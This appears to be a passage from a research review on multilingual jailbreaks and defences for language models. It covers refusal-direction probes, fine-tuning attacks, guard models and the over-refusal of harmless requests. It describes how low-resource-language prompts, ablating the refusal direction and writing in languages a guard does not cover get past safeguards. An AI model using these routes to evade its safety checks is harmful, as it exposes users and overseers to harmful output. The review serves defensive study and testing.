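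A probe is a simple classifier that uses activations to predict something about a prompt, such as whether it is harmful. One way to build a probe is to average the activations over many harmful prompts (*μ_H*), do the same for harmless prompts (*μ_N*), and take the difference. Scaled to length 1, the difference gives a direction *v*, and every prompt then has a score:

*v* = ( *μ_H* − *μ_N* ) ÷ length of ( *μ_H* − *μ_N* )

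score = *h* · *v*

Here *h* is the prompt's list of activations, and the dot means multiplying the two lists number by number and adding the results. Harmful prompts tend to score higher.

Researchers can also use the direction to change the model's behaviour. A direction *v* is a refusal direction if adding a multiple of it to the activations pushes the model towards refusing, even when the request is harmless, and removing the part of the activations that lies along *v* makes the model refuse less.

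The usual measure of a probe is its AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it can stay at 1 while every score falls. In this invented example, the model refuses any prompt that scores above 5.

| Invented example | Harmful prompts score | Harmless prompts score | AUC | Model refuses | After adding 4 to every score |
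|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 6 to 9 | −2 to 0 | 1 | Harmful only | Harmful only |
| Action failure | 2 to 4 | −4 to −1 | 1 | Nothing | Harmful only |
| Recognition failure | 2 to 4 | 2 to 4 | 0.5 | Nothing | Everything |

In both failures, adding to the scores makes the model refuse harmful requests. Only the harmless prompts reveal which failure it was.

### A refusal direction shared across languages

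In *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) built the PolyRefuse dataset by machine-translating harmful and harmless English prompts into 13 languages. They found that a refusal direction calculated from English prompts also controls refusal in the other languages. Removing that direction made the models comply with most harmful requests in every language tested. Directions calculated from German, Chinese or Thai worked about as well.

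Adding the English direction had the opposite effect. On the open model Gemma-2-9B, compliance with harmful requests fell to zero in most languages, but in Yoruba, the language with the weakest protection, it fell only from 58% to 28%.

Although the languages share a refusal direction, some have much less protection. Wang and colleagues attribute this to models being worse at recognising harmful prompts in those languages. They measured how clearly harmful and harmless prompts formed separate groups, using the silhouette score, which is higher when each prompt is closer to its own group than to the other. On Llama 3.1 8B, English scored 0.50 and four other languages between 0.22 and 0.32.

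The results for those four languages don't fit the explanation. Yoruba scored higher than German (0.32 versus 0.22), yet Llama complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German. Qwen2.5-7B showed the same reversal. Wang and colleagues acknowledge the anomaly and suggest that the Yoruba prompts form compact groups that are still poorly separated. Whether or not they are right, developers can't use this score to identify which languages are unsafe.

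Yoruba was also the only clearly low-resource language in the study. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, tested Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik on Qwen2.5-14B. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance in Belarusian from 24% to 1%, but left it at 41% in Bashkir, down from 88%, and at 43% in Tajik, down from 92%.

In Ivanova's tests, removing the direction calculated from Tajik raised compliance from 5% to 33% in English and from 25% to 72% in Belarusian, so it must overlap with the shared refusal signal. She nonetheless concludes that directions calculated from Bashkir or Tajik don't reliably change refusal in any language. The Bashkir direction most resembled the English one several layers after the layer used for her main tests, and the Tajik direction did so several layers before it. A probe that reads a single layer could therefore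 miss a signal present in another.

### The case for action failure

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) make the fullest argument for the other explanation in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*. They extended PolyRefuse to 23 languages, of which ten are high-resource, seven medium-resource and six low-resource (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba). The table shows the percentage of requests each model refused.

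| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |

Aziz and colleagues calculated a single direction from prompts in the ten high-resource languages. They read it at the layer where removing it reduced refusals most, which was a middle layer in each model. They scored prompts in the other languages along the same direction. Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the lowest values were well above chance. But the scores were lower in low-resource languages, so fewer harmful prompts reached the range in which the models refuse, as expected in an action failure.

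Adding the direction restored many refusals, though it had to be added more strongly for low-resource languages than for high-resource ones. That alone doesn't show that the models had recognised the harm, because adding the direction can also make a model refuse harmless requests. Stronger evidence comes from a further experiment, in which Aziz and colleagues trained a classifier on the activations and adjusted it with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each low-resource language. They added the direction only when the classifier labelled a prompt harmful, and removed it otherwise.

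Averaged over the three models and six languages, refusals of harmful requests rose from 43.9% to 67.2%, while refusals of harmless ones rose only from 9.9% to 12.7%. The classifier's only input was the activations, so they must have contained information that distinguished the two sets of prompts. The method also raised refusals of harmful requests in Indonesian and three regional languages on a benchmark that includes locally written prompts.

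On Gemma, almost all the remaining failures were harmful prompts that the classifier had missed, but on Qwen, the classifier had correctly flagged 68% of the prompts that the model still didn't refuse. In Amharic, the classifier flagged 84% of harmful prompts, but Qwen refused only 32% even with the added push.

Some of these cases may not be safety failures in the ordinary sense. The judge counted garbled or irrelevant answers as non-refusals, and before the intervention Qwen refused about 4% of harmful requests in Amharic and 5% of harmless ones. It scored 26% on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge in Amharic, which is about chance level. But Gemma also scored close to chance in Amharic, so the way the test was run may partly explain the low scores.

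*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) shows how poor comprehension can distort safety results. In four models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, harmful answers fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in lower-resource languages, but refusals stayed near 25%. The difference came largely from failed answers, which rose from 8.2% to 22.0%. In larger and closed models, at least 70% of non-harmful answers in every language were real refusals. Most research on activations uses small models, where poor comprehension is hardest to separate from poor safety.

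### Harder harmless prompts

A probe could achieve the high AUCs simply by using differences in topic, wording and length between PolyRefuse's harmful and harmless prompts, without detecting harm. The harmful prompts come from collections such as AdvBench, while the harmless ones are everyday instructions from a different source.

*Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* (Balani and Panda, 2026) tested this possibility by training probes on English prompts and applying them to nine other languages. It did this first with everyday instructions as the harmless prompts and then with XSTest, which includes harmless requests worded like harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. These are the AUCs on Qwen2.5-7B.

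| Language | Everyday harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Arabic | 1.000 | 0.961 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

The results on Aya Expanse 8B were similar. In Amharic, a probe that seemed nearly perfect could hardly distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones that resembled them. Balani and Panda conclude that the signal for harm itself weakens in low-resource languages, and that Aziz and colleagues' evidence can't show otherwise.

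They may be overstating the case. They used a small translation model, and a single mistranslated word can erase the difference between harmful and harmless prompts that look alike. They translated the prompts back into English and compared them with the originals. The Telugu, Arabic and Vietnamese prompts matched about equally well, but the AUC fell much further in Telugu. This is evidence against generally poor translation as the cause, but the comparison measures overlapping strings of characters, so it could miss a single crucial mistranslation. They also describe both halves of XSTest as safe, although their prompt counts match the published collection of 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests.

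Applying a probe trained on English prompts to Amharic ones also tests whether the model represents harm the same way in both languages. If harmful and harmless Amharic prompts separate along a different direction, the English probe will miss that separation.

The internal analysis in *Minionese* avoids this problem. Ifebi and colleagues trained separate probes for each language, using harmful requests matched with harmless versions of similar structure and length. The probes' AUC was about 0.85 or higher in the three better-resourced groups, which include Hindi and Swahili, but fell close to chance in the later layers for Yoruba and Zulu. They conclude that languages such as Hindi typically show action failures, while in the lowest-resource group the recognition of harm itself breaks down.

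Ifebi and colleagues' other measurements are harder to interpret. When they sorted each layer's failures by type, most were "mixed", meaning that both the harm signal and the refusal signal were too weak. In none was the harm signal strong but refusal suppressed. Languages with a stronger harm signal tended to have a weaker refusal signal in Llama and Aya, but a stronger one in Qwen. The analysis is also correlational, as they acknowledge, because they did not change the activations to see whether refusals returned.

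These findings partly conflict, and different models can't explain it because Aziz and colleagues, Balani and Panda, and Ifebi and colleagues all tested Qwen2.5-7B. Their languages also overlap. The studies differ mainly in their harmless prompts, the language used to train the probe and the layer probed. Aziz and colleagues found a usable signal for Yoruba in the middle layers using everyday harmless prompts, whereas Ifebi and colleagues found almost none in the later layers using matched ones, so both results could be correct.

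The evidence favours action failure for languages such as Hindi, where even look-alike prompts remain well separated. For Amharic, Yoruba and Zulu, recognition failure is a serious possibility in small open models, although Gemma refused 73% of harmful Amharic requests without any intervention. Swahili and Telugu fall somewhere between. The title of Aziz and colleagues' paper is therefore too broad, but the evidence better supports the abstract's narrower claim that a complete absence of harmfulness information can't explain many of the failures.

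### Damage in one language spreads to others

Fine-tuning experiments provide a different kind of evidence. In *Towards Understanding the Fragility of Multilingual LLMs against Fine-Tuning Attacks*, Poppi, Yong and colleagues (2024) trained Qwen-2-7B and Llama 3.1 8B on 100 harmful requests with compliant answers, all in one language. They repeated this for several languages and tested each model in nine. Training in any one language also made the models much less safe in the others, but their scores on a multilingual knowledge test did not drop much.

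Poppi and colleagues then estimated how much each weight change from the harmful training had contributed to the new behaviour. Copying the top 20% of the altered weights into the original model did about as much damage as copying all of them. The researchers also compared which weights mattered in different languages, and concluded that the models store safety information in a form largely independent of language.

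Refusal in different languages must therefore depend partly on shared weights, which fits the shared refusal direction. But each language could still have its own way of detecting harm. If they all relied on the same final step to refuse, damaging that step would weaken refusal in every language. And 20% of the weights is still well over a billion numbers, many of which probably serve other purposes too.

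Safety repairs made in English may not spread to other languages as easily as damage does. Harmful training only has to weaken refusals that the model already produces, while a repair in English would have to produce refusals in languages where the model rarely refuses. Evidence that refusal training transfers poorly between languages suggests that the repair is harder.

### Predictions for added prefixes

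None of these studies tested RPO or PAT, so what follows is inference. In an action failure, the model's signal for harm is too weak to trigger a refusal. A defensive prefix that strengthens refusal might make up the difference, even if its tokens were optimised on English prompts. In a recognition failure, the model has no signal that distinguishes harmful requests from harmless ones. A prefix could make it more cautious about everything in that language, but shouldn't make it more selective.

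PAT's results in Bengali fit the first prediction, although general caution could also explain them. Claude Sonnet 4 caught its own unsafe answers in Chinese and Turkish, which is better evidence of action failure in a stronger model. But it was judging finished answers, which may be easier than judging disguised requests.

A prefix also isn't guaranteed to fix an action failure. DRO, the optimised safety prompt, made one model less safe in Greek, although the three models that Aziz and colleagues tested refused between 75% and 94% of harmful Greek requests without a safety prompt. DRO was tested on a different model, but a prompt tuned in English may fail to strengthen the refusal signal in another language.

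Balani and Panda suggest adding the English direction to the activations and checking whether harmful prompts separate from harmless look-alikes again. The result would be hard to interpret, because adding the same amount to every prompt leaves their order unchanged at that layer. A better experiment would repeat Aziz and colleagues' selective intervention with harder prompts. Native speakers of Hindi, Swahili, Amharic and Yoruba would write pairs of requests that differ only in whether they are harmful. The model would first restate each request, so that researchers could exclude any it misunderstood. They would then run every remaining pair without protection, with the classifier-guided intervention, and with a PAT or RPO string.

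If the model has recognised the harm, the intervention should make it refuse the harmful prompt in each pair and still answer the harmless one. Otherwise, it will refuse both or neither, and the string should do no better. If the intervention works but the string doesn't, the model has recognised the harm but the string isn't triggering a refusal, so it would be worth searching for a new string using prompts in that language.

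## Which defences have been built for many languages?

RPO and PAT use English prompts to search for their defensive strings. In May 2025, Li and colleagues published Multilingual Collaborative Defense (MCD), which runs a similar search in five languages at once. Other teams have retrained models on translated examples or built guard models that work in many languages.

### A safety prompt tuned in five languages

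MCD starts with an ordinary safety prompt, an English paragraph instructing the model to be helpful and avoid harmful content. The model turns this text into lists of numbers, which MCD adjusts without changing the model's weights. MCD extends DRO, the English-tuned method that worked well on OpenChat-3.5 in English but badly in Greek.

Li and colleagues read the model's activations at the end of each request and estimate from them how harmful the request looks and how likely the model is to refuse it. They then adjust the prompt to make this total small:

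loss = L_h + L_r + 0.001 · L_m + 0.001 · L_U

L_h and L_r fall when the prompt raises the two estimates for harmful requests and lowers them for harmless ones. L_U discourages unrelated changes to the activations. L_m combines the languages. If *x_i* stands for the activations produced by a request in language *i*, then

L_m = distance between *x_i* and the average activations for the same request in the other languages

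Each language takes a turn as *i*. The model's internal representation of a request in Irish should therefore become similar to that of the same request in English, Danish, Korean and Greek. The training set has 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions, in harmful-harmless pairs that share a verb. Li and colleagues translated the questions into the other four languages.

The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded on OpenChat-3.5 for 100 AdvBench requests. For the third row, Li and colleagues trained DRO on all five languages without L_m.

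| Prompt | English | Danish | Korean | Greek | Irish |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety prompt | 6 | 16 | 20 | 46 | 54 |
| DRO, English only | 2 | 15 | 11 | 60 | 52 |
| DRO, five languages | 0 | 3 | 7 | 35 | 50 |
| MCD | 2 | 4 | 3 | 33 | 15 |

DRO had raised the rate in Greek, but training on all five languages brought it below that of the ordinary safety prompt. In Irish, this training made little difference, and the rate fell substantially only when L_m was added. On MaliciousInstruct, another list of 100 harmful requests, adding L_m to the five-language training cut the average rate from 15.6% to 4.0%. (The paper's main table gives the average as 7.6%, but its own five figures average 4.0%.) On AdvBench, a third of the Greek requests still succeeded against MCD, so the language gap remained.

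Li and colleagues tested whether the protection carries over to new languages by running MultiJail's 315 requests on Qwen2.5-7B. Harmful answers fell from 36 to 16 in Italian and from 26 to 14 in Arabic, neither of which was used in MCD training. The proportional drop was about the same in English, where harmful answers fell from 29 to 14. This is encouraging, but the model was already fairly safe in both new languages. A language that was not used in training and has weak protection, such as Yoruba, would be a harder test.

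The judge may also have made MCD look more effective outside English than it was. Li and colleagues used the guard model Llama Guard 2, which flagged 89% of the MaliciousInstruct requests as harmful in English but only 63% in Danish and 66% in Greek. On AdvBench, it flagged 88% or 89% in all three languages. Li and colleagues did not publish this check for Irish, where MCD made its largest gains. A weak judge affects every row of the table, so the ranking of the methods is more reliable than the rates.

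MCD takes few resources to train, since it needs only 200 questions and their translations, and Li and colleagues ran all their experiments on four A100 GPUs. However, it needs access to the model's internals and produces a set of numbers fitted to one model, so it can't be pasted into a closed model the way the RPO and PAT defences were. It also makes the model somewhat less useful. On AlpacaEval, where a judge compares answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, a Mistral model's win rate fell from 29.55% to 25.21%. That test is in English, so the loss in Korean or Irish is unknown.

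Li and colleagues caution that MCD may be hard to apply to models that are already well protected, and could even harm them. Their example is Qwen2.5-14B, which gave no harmful answers to the AdvBench requests in English and one each in Danish and Korean. In Irish it gave 59 harmful answers, and 64 with the ordinary safety prompt. They report no MCD results for this model, although it clearly needs more protection in Irish.

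### Training other languages to match English

Retraining was the first multilingual defence. In 2023, Deng and colleagues proposed Self-Defence, which starts with a small set of English examples, some about safety and some about general usefulness. A model expands this set and translates it into the target languages for fine-tuning. But the translations are often poor in low-resource languages, and later methods that learn from pairs of better and worse answers are sensitive to such errors.

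Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *MPO*, try to get round this by using the model's behaviour in English as a reference. MPO stands for multilingual reward gap optimisation. For any request, take a safe answer and an unsafe one. The reward gap measures how strongly the model prefers the safe answer, with each answer's length counted in tokens:

gap = log p( safe answer ) ÷ its length − log p( unsafe answer ) ÷ its length

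On Llama 3.1 8B, the average gap in per-token log-probability between the safe and unsafe answers was 1.58 in English, 0.60 in Arabic and 0.04 in Bengali. Per token, the safe answer was therefore nearly five times as probable as the unsafe one in English, but only about 4% more probable in Bengali. Attack success rates on the same 100 requests were 9% in English, 15% in Arabic and 55% in Bengali.

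MPO trains the model to bring the gap in each language up to the English one:

loss = ( β · gap in the other language − English gap )² + ( change in English activations )²

The English gap comes from the original model and stays fixed during training. β is a scaling factor of 1 or 1.5. Squaring the first term penalises overshooting as well as falling short, so training doesn't keep widening the gap. The second term keeps the model's handling of English prompts close to what it was.

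The data consist of 100 harmful English requests, each with the model's own refusal as the safe answer and an unsafe answer from an existing dataset. Google Translate then produces versions in Chinese, Japanese, Korean, Arabic, Bengali and Swahili. The table shows attack success rates (%) on MultiJail before and after MPO.

| Model | English | Chinese | Korean | Arabic | Bengali | Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
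| Llama 3.1 8B | 14.6 → 2.2 | 20.3 → 1.0 | 52.4 → 4.8 | 16.8 → 1.9 | 49.5 → 12.4 | 37.8 → 10.8 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.5 → 0.6 | 9.5 → 4.8 | 14.6 → 7.0 | 4.1 → 3.8 | 20.3 → 16.5 | 14.6 → 7.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 12.7 → 7.3 | 10.2 → 6.7 | 15.9 → 8.9 | 15.9 → 13.0 | 73.0 → 53.7 | 98.1 → 92.4 |

Llama improved greatly in every language. The training had little effect on Qwen in Swahili, but this may be due more to poor comprehension than to poor safety. Qwen scored only 2.4 out of 10 on a Swahili version of MT-Bench. Safety training can't do much for a model that doesn't understand the request, and Zhao and colleagues count irrelevant answers as successful attacks.

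They also tested requests that mix up to ten languages. The attack success rate fell from 18.1% to 1.6% on Llama and from 34.6% to 26.4% on Qwen. This is the only test that might include languages not used in training, since the training covered every language in the table.

Zhao and colleagues' figures for Llama don't support their argument that matching the English gap request by request gives a better signal than aiming for one fixed number. With a fixed target of 1.58, the English average, the mean attack success rate on MultiJail was 5.1% and the MT-Bench average was 5.17, compared with 6.0% and 5.25 for MPO. The size of the target seems to matter more than the language it comes from. Using Bengali's very small gap as the reference left an attack success rate of 58.2%, and a fixed target of 0.1 left 56.9%. Arabic's gap gave 17.0%, and a fixed target of 0.5 gave 21.2%. Raising the target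 to 2.0 cut the rate to 2.1% but lowered the MT-Bench average to 4.47. English may therefore be useful mainly because its gap is large enough to make the model safer but not so large that it damages the model.

The defence mostly preserved the model's usefulness on ordinary tasks. Llama's MT-Bench score rose from 3.98 to 4.11 in Bengali and barely changed in Swahili. Its accuracy on a general-knowledge test fell from 41.4% to 40.1% in Bengali and from 40.6% to 38.7% in Swahili. Much of this depends on the second term of the loss. Without it, the model was slightly safer, but its Japanese MT-Bench score dropped from 5.26 to 4.41.

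Retraining can also make a model less safe. Zhao and colleagues trained Llama on the same translated data with nine other methods, and two of them reduced its safety on MultiJail. The worst, CPO, raised the average attack success rate from 31.9% to 44.2%. Zhang, Liu and colleagues trained three small open models on refusals from OpenAI's o1-mini, which weakened the models' safety (*Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*). A developer who trains a model on multilingual refusals should therefore compare its safety with the original's in every language before releasing it.

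### Guard models that read many languages

Unlike MCD or MPO, a guard model can also protect a closed model. In *PolyGuard*, Kumar, Jain and colleagues (2025) trained a family of guards for 17 languages, including Arabic, Hindi, Korean and Thai but not Bengali, Swahili or Yoruba. PolyGuard reads a prompt and any answer to it, then reports whether each is harmful, which kinds of harm each contains and whether the model refused.

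The training set has 1.91 million examples. About 1.47 million are machine translations of an English safety dataset, and the rest are real conversations between people and chatbots in many languages. When Kumar and colleagues trained the larger Qwen-based version on real conversations alone, its F1 score on their translated test set was 64.7 out of 100, against 85.0 with translations alone. On a collection of outside datasets, the version trained on real conversations caught slightly more harmful text. A guard trained on translations therefore has an advantage on a translated benchmark, and its score there may overstate how well it will handle what people really type.

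The next table compares PolyGuard with Meta's open guard model, Llama Guard 3, and the moderation services that OpenAI and Google offered developers in early 2025. The figures are F1 scores out of 100, and "other" is the average for the non-English languages. Kumar and colleagues generated the labels automatically.

| Guard | MultiJail, English | MultiJail, other | XSafety, English | XSafety, other | Mixed languages |
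|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PolyGuard (7B) | 93.9 | 86.4 | 72.1 | 35.3 | 88.6 |
| Llama Guard 3 (8B) | 79.9 | 78.1 | 60.8 | 25.7 | 79.8 |
| OpenAI moderation | 82.6 | 66.9 | 58.0 | 22.5 | 74.2 |
| Google moderation | 83.1 | 80.9 | 50.4 | 41.8 | 82.2 |

Every guard did worse outside English, but the size of the drop depended on the test. Llama Guard 3 lost 2 points on MultiJail and 35 on XSafety. Google's service beat PolyGuard on XSafety in languages other than English, which Kumar and colleagues attribute to XSafety's shorter prompts. Llama Guard 3 beat PolyGuard both in English and in other languages on a set of prompts collected by OpenAI and machine-translated for this test.

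Averages over languages can hide severe weaknesses. Kumar and colleagues also measured the share of toxic texts each guard caught in several single-language collections. PolyGuard caught 85% in English, 84% in Portuguese, 65% in Ukrainian and 46% in Thai. Llama Guard 3 caught 40%, 54%, 10% and 12% respectively in the same languages. Comparisons between languages are rough because the collections contain different material. But PolyGuard caught a smaller share in Thai than in Ukrainian, although it was trained on Thai and not on Ukrainian. *PL-Guard* (2025), a hand-labelled safety benchmark for Polish, lists Thai among the eight languages that Llama Guard supports, so official support evidently doesn't guarantee good detection.

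Jailbreaks may widen the gap. *SEALGuard* (2025) found that the 8B version of Llama Guard blocked 58.8% of plain unsafe prompts in English but only 41.0% of jailbreak prompts in English and nine Southeast Asian languages. Since the language and the attack changed together, we can't tell which caused the drop. The 1B version blocked about 45% in both cases.

Running a guard adds a second model to every exchange, but that model can be small. PolyGuard's smallest version has half a billion parameters and scored 83.8 on the team's own test of harmful requests, close to the 7B version's 87.1. The gap was wider on MultiJail outside English, where the smallest version scored 73.6 and the 7B version 86.4. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* cites newer guards such as MrGuard, which adds a reasoning step, and Sentra-Guard, which keeps people involved.

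### Using English as an intermediary

If a model is safest in English, a developer could try to draw on what it already knows about safety in English when a request arrives in another language. Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) take this approach in *English as Defense Proxy*. They object that the usual alternative, safety training in each language, requires vast amounts of data for each one and forces a trade-off between safety and usefulness. MPO used only 100 translated examples per language, which weakens the first objection. It also kept most of Llama's usefulness, though its results with higher targets show that the trade-off is real.

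A simpler option is for the service to translate the prompt into English and run an English guard on the translation. If the guard flags nothing, the main model receives the original prompt. The service can screen the answer in the same way.

Kumar and colleagues did not test this arrangement, but their scores indicate what it could achieve. MultiJail and XSafety were both written in English and then translated, so the English version of each prompt is what a perfect translation back would produce. For OpenAI's service, perfect translation would raise the score on non-English prompts from 66.9 to 82.6 on MultiJail and from 22.5 to 58.0 on XSafety. PolyGuard scores 86.4 on MultiJail without translation, higher than OpenAI's service would score even with perfect translation. On XSafety, PolyGuard scores only 35.3, compared with 58.0 for OpenAI's service with perfect translation, so translating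 first could help a great deal there.

Real translation will fall short of this. Kumar and colleagues had three people label each of 50 English texts, and each of its translations into 16 languages, as harmful or not. The majority labels for the originals and the translations agreed at 0.94, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. The annotators agreed with one another at only 0.46. For these languages, then, translating a text changed the majority label less often than using a different annotator might.

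But these texts were translated out of English, whereas a screening service has to translate into it. Text that began in English also tends to translate back easily. Slang, local insults and references to local events may not, nor may text in languages that translation tools handle poorly. One wrong word can matter, as with Balani and Panda's look-alike prompts, and an error can either let through a harmful request or block a harmless one. The step that identifies the language could also misidentify Hindi typed in Latin letters. Because the translator and the main model are separate systems, an attacker can look for requests that they interpret differently.

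Translation also delays every message and, if the developer uses an outside service, sends private conversations to another company. A multilingual guard avoids both problems if it works in the user's language.

### Do filters wrongly block harmless text in other languages?

A guard tuned in English could block harmless requests in another language just because the language is unfamiliar. Most of the scores above don't show whether this happens. PolyGuard's tests on toxic texts include only unsafe examples, so a guard that blocked everything would score 100%. F1 falls when a guard blocks harmless text, but also when it misses harmful text, so a low score doesn't show which error caused it.

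One direct measurement comes from Li and colleagues' check of their judge. They ran Llama Guard 2 on MCD's training questions, and the accuracy, precision and recall that they report are enough to recover the counts:

| Language | Harmful questions flagged, of 100 | Harmless questions flagged, of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 81 | 0 |
| Danish | 62 | 1 |
| Greek | 72 | 1 |

In this test, the guard's problem outside English was that it missed harmful content, not that it blocked harmless questions. The harmless questions were a reasonably hard test, because each shares a verb with a harmful one. But with only 100 questions, the true rate of wrongful blocking could still be as high as about 5%, which would be a serious nuisance in a service with millions of users. The result also covers only one guard and two languages besides English, both European.

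Other filters may behave worse. Li and colleagues tested one that blocks text to which the model assigns a low probability, with a threshold set from their own training questions. It stopped almost none of the translated attacks, and the Mistral model's AlpacaEval win rate in English fell from 29.55% to 17.23%, presumably because the filter blocked many harmless instructions. The same threshold could block even more of them in a language that the model predicts less well, but the paper doesn't report AlpacaEval results in other languages.

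PolyGuard's training labels might also make it too cautious. Where two automatic judges disagreed about the type of harm in the English data, a third model decided, and Kumar and colleagues note that it tended to find harm. They then copied the English labels to the translations, so a harmful sentence mistranslated as a harmless one would keep its harmful label and train the guard to block harmless text.

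The evidence on over-refusal is better for defences that act inside the model. Aziz and colleagues compared how often models refused harmful and harmless requests in six low-resource languages. Without a defence, the difference averaged about 34 points, and their classifier-guided method widened it to 54.5 points. AdaSteer, an existing method that also changes activations, narrowed it to 6.8 points because it made the models refuse so many harmless requests. A test with only harmful requests would not have shown this. CAST, another such method, barely changed the difference, leaving it at 33.6 points.

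Aziz and colleagues' judge tended to misclassify answers as refusals, so the true over-refusal rates may be somewhat lower. Their harmless prompts were also everyday instructions, not prompts that resemble harmful ones. Even so, measuring over-refusal in Amharic or Khmer took little more than translated harmless prompts, and the developers of other defences could do the same.

Depending on the model, developers may not need to collect new examples in every language to adjust the classifier. On Gemma, a classifier adjusted with examples from one low-resource language worked almost as well in the others, with an average F1 of 0.908 compared with 0.912 in the same language. On Llama, the average F1 dropped from 0.804 in the same language to 0.628 in the others.

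### Translated prompts are not adaptive attacks

The table compares the multilingual defences for which the papers give results. The last column refers to attacks designed with knowledge of the defence.

| Defence | What it changes | Languages in training | Prompts in the attack tests | Check on harmless requests | Adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCD | Safety prompt | 5 | Translated | English instructions only | No |
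| MPO | Weights | 7 | Translated, mixed languages | General ability, by language | No |
| PolyGuard | Separate guard | 17 | Translated, mixed languages, real conversations | Included in some F1 scores | No |
| Aziz and colleagues' method | Activations | 10, plus examples from the target language | Translated, some written locally | Refusal rate in six languages | No |

The low attack success rates in this section therefore apply mostly to people who translate a harmful request and do nothing else, or who ask in their own language, such as Bengali. They are much weaker evidence of how well the defences resist a determined attacker. PAT, for example, lost much of its protection in English once attackers knew the prefix, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that a safety prompt alone is ineffective against other kinds of jailbreak.

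The easiest way for an attacker to adapt to a multilingual defence is to choose a language it doesn't cover. An attacker facing PolyGuard can read its list of 17 languages and write in Swahili instead. MCD's results in Italian and Arabic and PolyGuard's in Ukrainian suggest that some protection would remain, but none of these is a low-resource language. A developer could test for this without devising a new attack, by leaving several low-resource languages out of training and reporting the worst result among them.

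## Which languages, prompts and testers should a programme choose?

A testing programme can't cover every language that a model can write, so the developer has to choose. Existing datasets are a poor guide because they cover languages very unevenly. Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues (2026), in *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English*, reviewed 43 papers from 2021 to 2025 and found 111 languages in their datasets. Chinese appeared in 22 datasets and French in 19, but Burmese in only one. About 85% of the datasets included an Indo-European language, such as Spanish or Hindi, while fewer than 11% included a Turkic language, such as Turkish, or a Dravidian one, such as Telugu.

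### Four rules for choosing languages

A developer could choose languages by number of users, amount of training text, variety of scripts and language families, or known weakness. Suppose the developer can afford to test three of the nine non-English languages that Atil and colleagues covered. The table shows which three the developer would select under each rule. The last three rows use the average unsafe rates on HarmBench.

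| Rule | Languages selected |
|---|---|
| Most speakers worldwide | Chinese, Spanish, Arabic |
| Least text on the web | Bengali, Swahili, Telugu |
| Most varied scripts and families (one possible choice) | Chinese, Arabic, Telugu |
| Highest unsafe rate, standard queries | Telugu, Bengali, Swahili |
| Highest unsafe rate, template attack | Bengali, Chinese, Turkish |
| Highest unsafe rate, logic attack | Arabic, German, Chinese |

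Chinese is on four of the lists and Korean is on none. Choosing languages by weakness under standard queries gives the same three as choosing by least text, but the list changes when an attack is added, and it differs between attacks.

The number of users is a good starting point for protecting ordinary people, though the developer should count the users of its own service and not speakers worldwide. It can then estimate how much harm to expect:

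harmful answers in a language = harmful requests received × unsafe rate

With standard queries, the unsafe rate was 31.5% in Telugu and 6.9% in Spanish. Spanish speakers would receive more harmful answers in total if they sent more than about 4.6 times as many harmful requests as Telugu speakers. But each harmful request would be more likely to get a harmful answer in Telugu, and a programme that looked only at totals might never test the smaller languages.

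Choosing languages by how much training text they have requires no testing, so it is useful for a first guess, but it ignores the model's safety training. Choosing languages from different scripts and language families helps expose defences that depend on features of English. For example, a filter that looks for English words might catch a few requests in German and none in Telugu.

Known weakness in a language matters most when the concern is an attacker, who can use the weakest language whether or not the developer supports it. Singhania and colleagues tested four of Meta's Llama models, which could converse in Arabic and Japanese although neither was officially supported. All four were safer in Arabic than in Hindi, which Meta did support, and least safe in Japanese.

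The rules work best together. The developer could first run machine-translated requests, with and without a jailbreak, in every language the model can converse in. The full test would then cover the languages with the most users, those with the worst results in the first run, and a few chosen at random and excluded from any fixes.

### Dialects, romanised spelling and mixed languages

A programme that chooses Hindi also has to choose which form of Hindi to test. "How is the weather today?" is आज मौसम कैसा है in the standard script. Many people type it in Latin letters, which has no fixed spelling, as *aaj mausam kaisa hai*, or mix in English, as in *aaj weather kaisa hai*. The model receives different tokens in each case.

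Researchers sometimes remove this variety before testing. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism*, Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues (2024) collected prompts that Hindi speakers had typed in Latin letters, then converted them to Hindi script with Google's transliteration tool. Their results therefore don't cover the romanised Hindi that the speakers typed. This could matter a great deal, because Llama 3.1 8B rarely refused romanised Hindi in Ifebi and colleagues' tests.

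Differences between dialects can also disappear from the results. Krasnodębska and colleagues had to count Brazilian and European Portuguese as one language because not all researchers specify which they tested. *Toxicity Red-Teaming* (Hu, Hee and colleagues, 2025) treats a local variety separately. Its safety benchmark for Singapore covers Singlish, a local form of English influenced by Chinese, Malay and Tamil, alongside those three languages.

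Each written form should be tested as a separate condition with the same requests, so that any difference in the results comes from the form. Speakers of the language can advise on which forms are common. A test meant to cover attackers should also include rarely used forms, such as romanised Korean, because software can produce them easily.

### How a bad translation can make a model look safe

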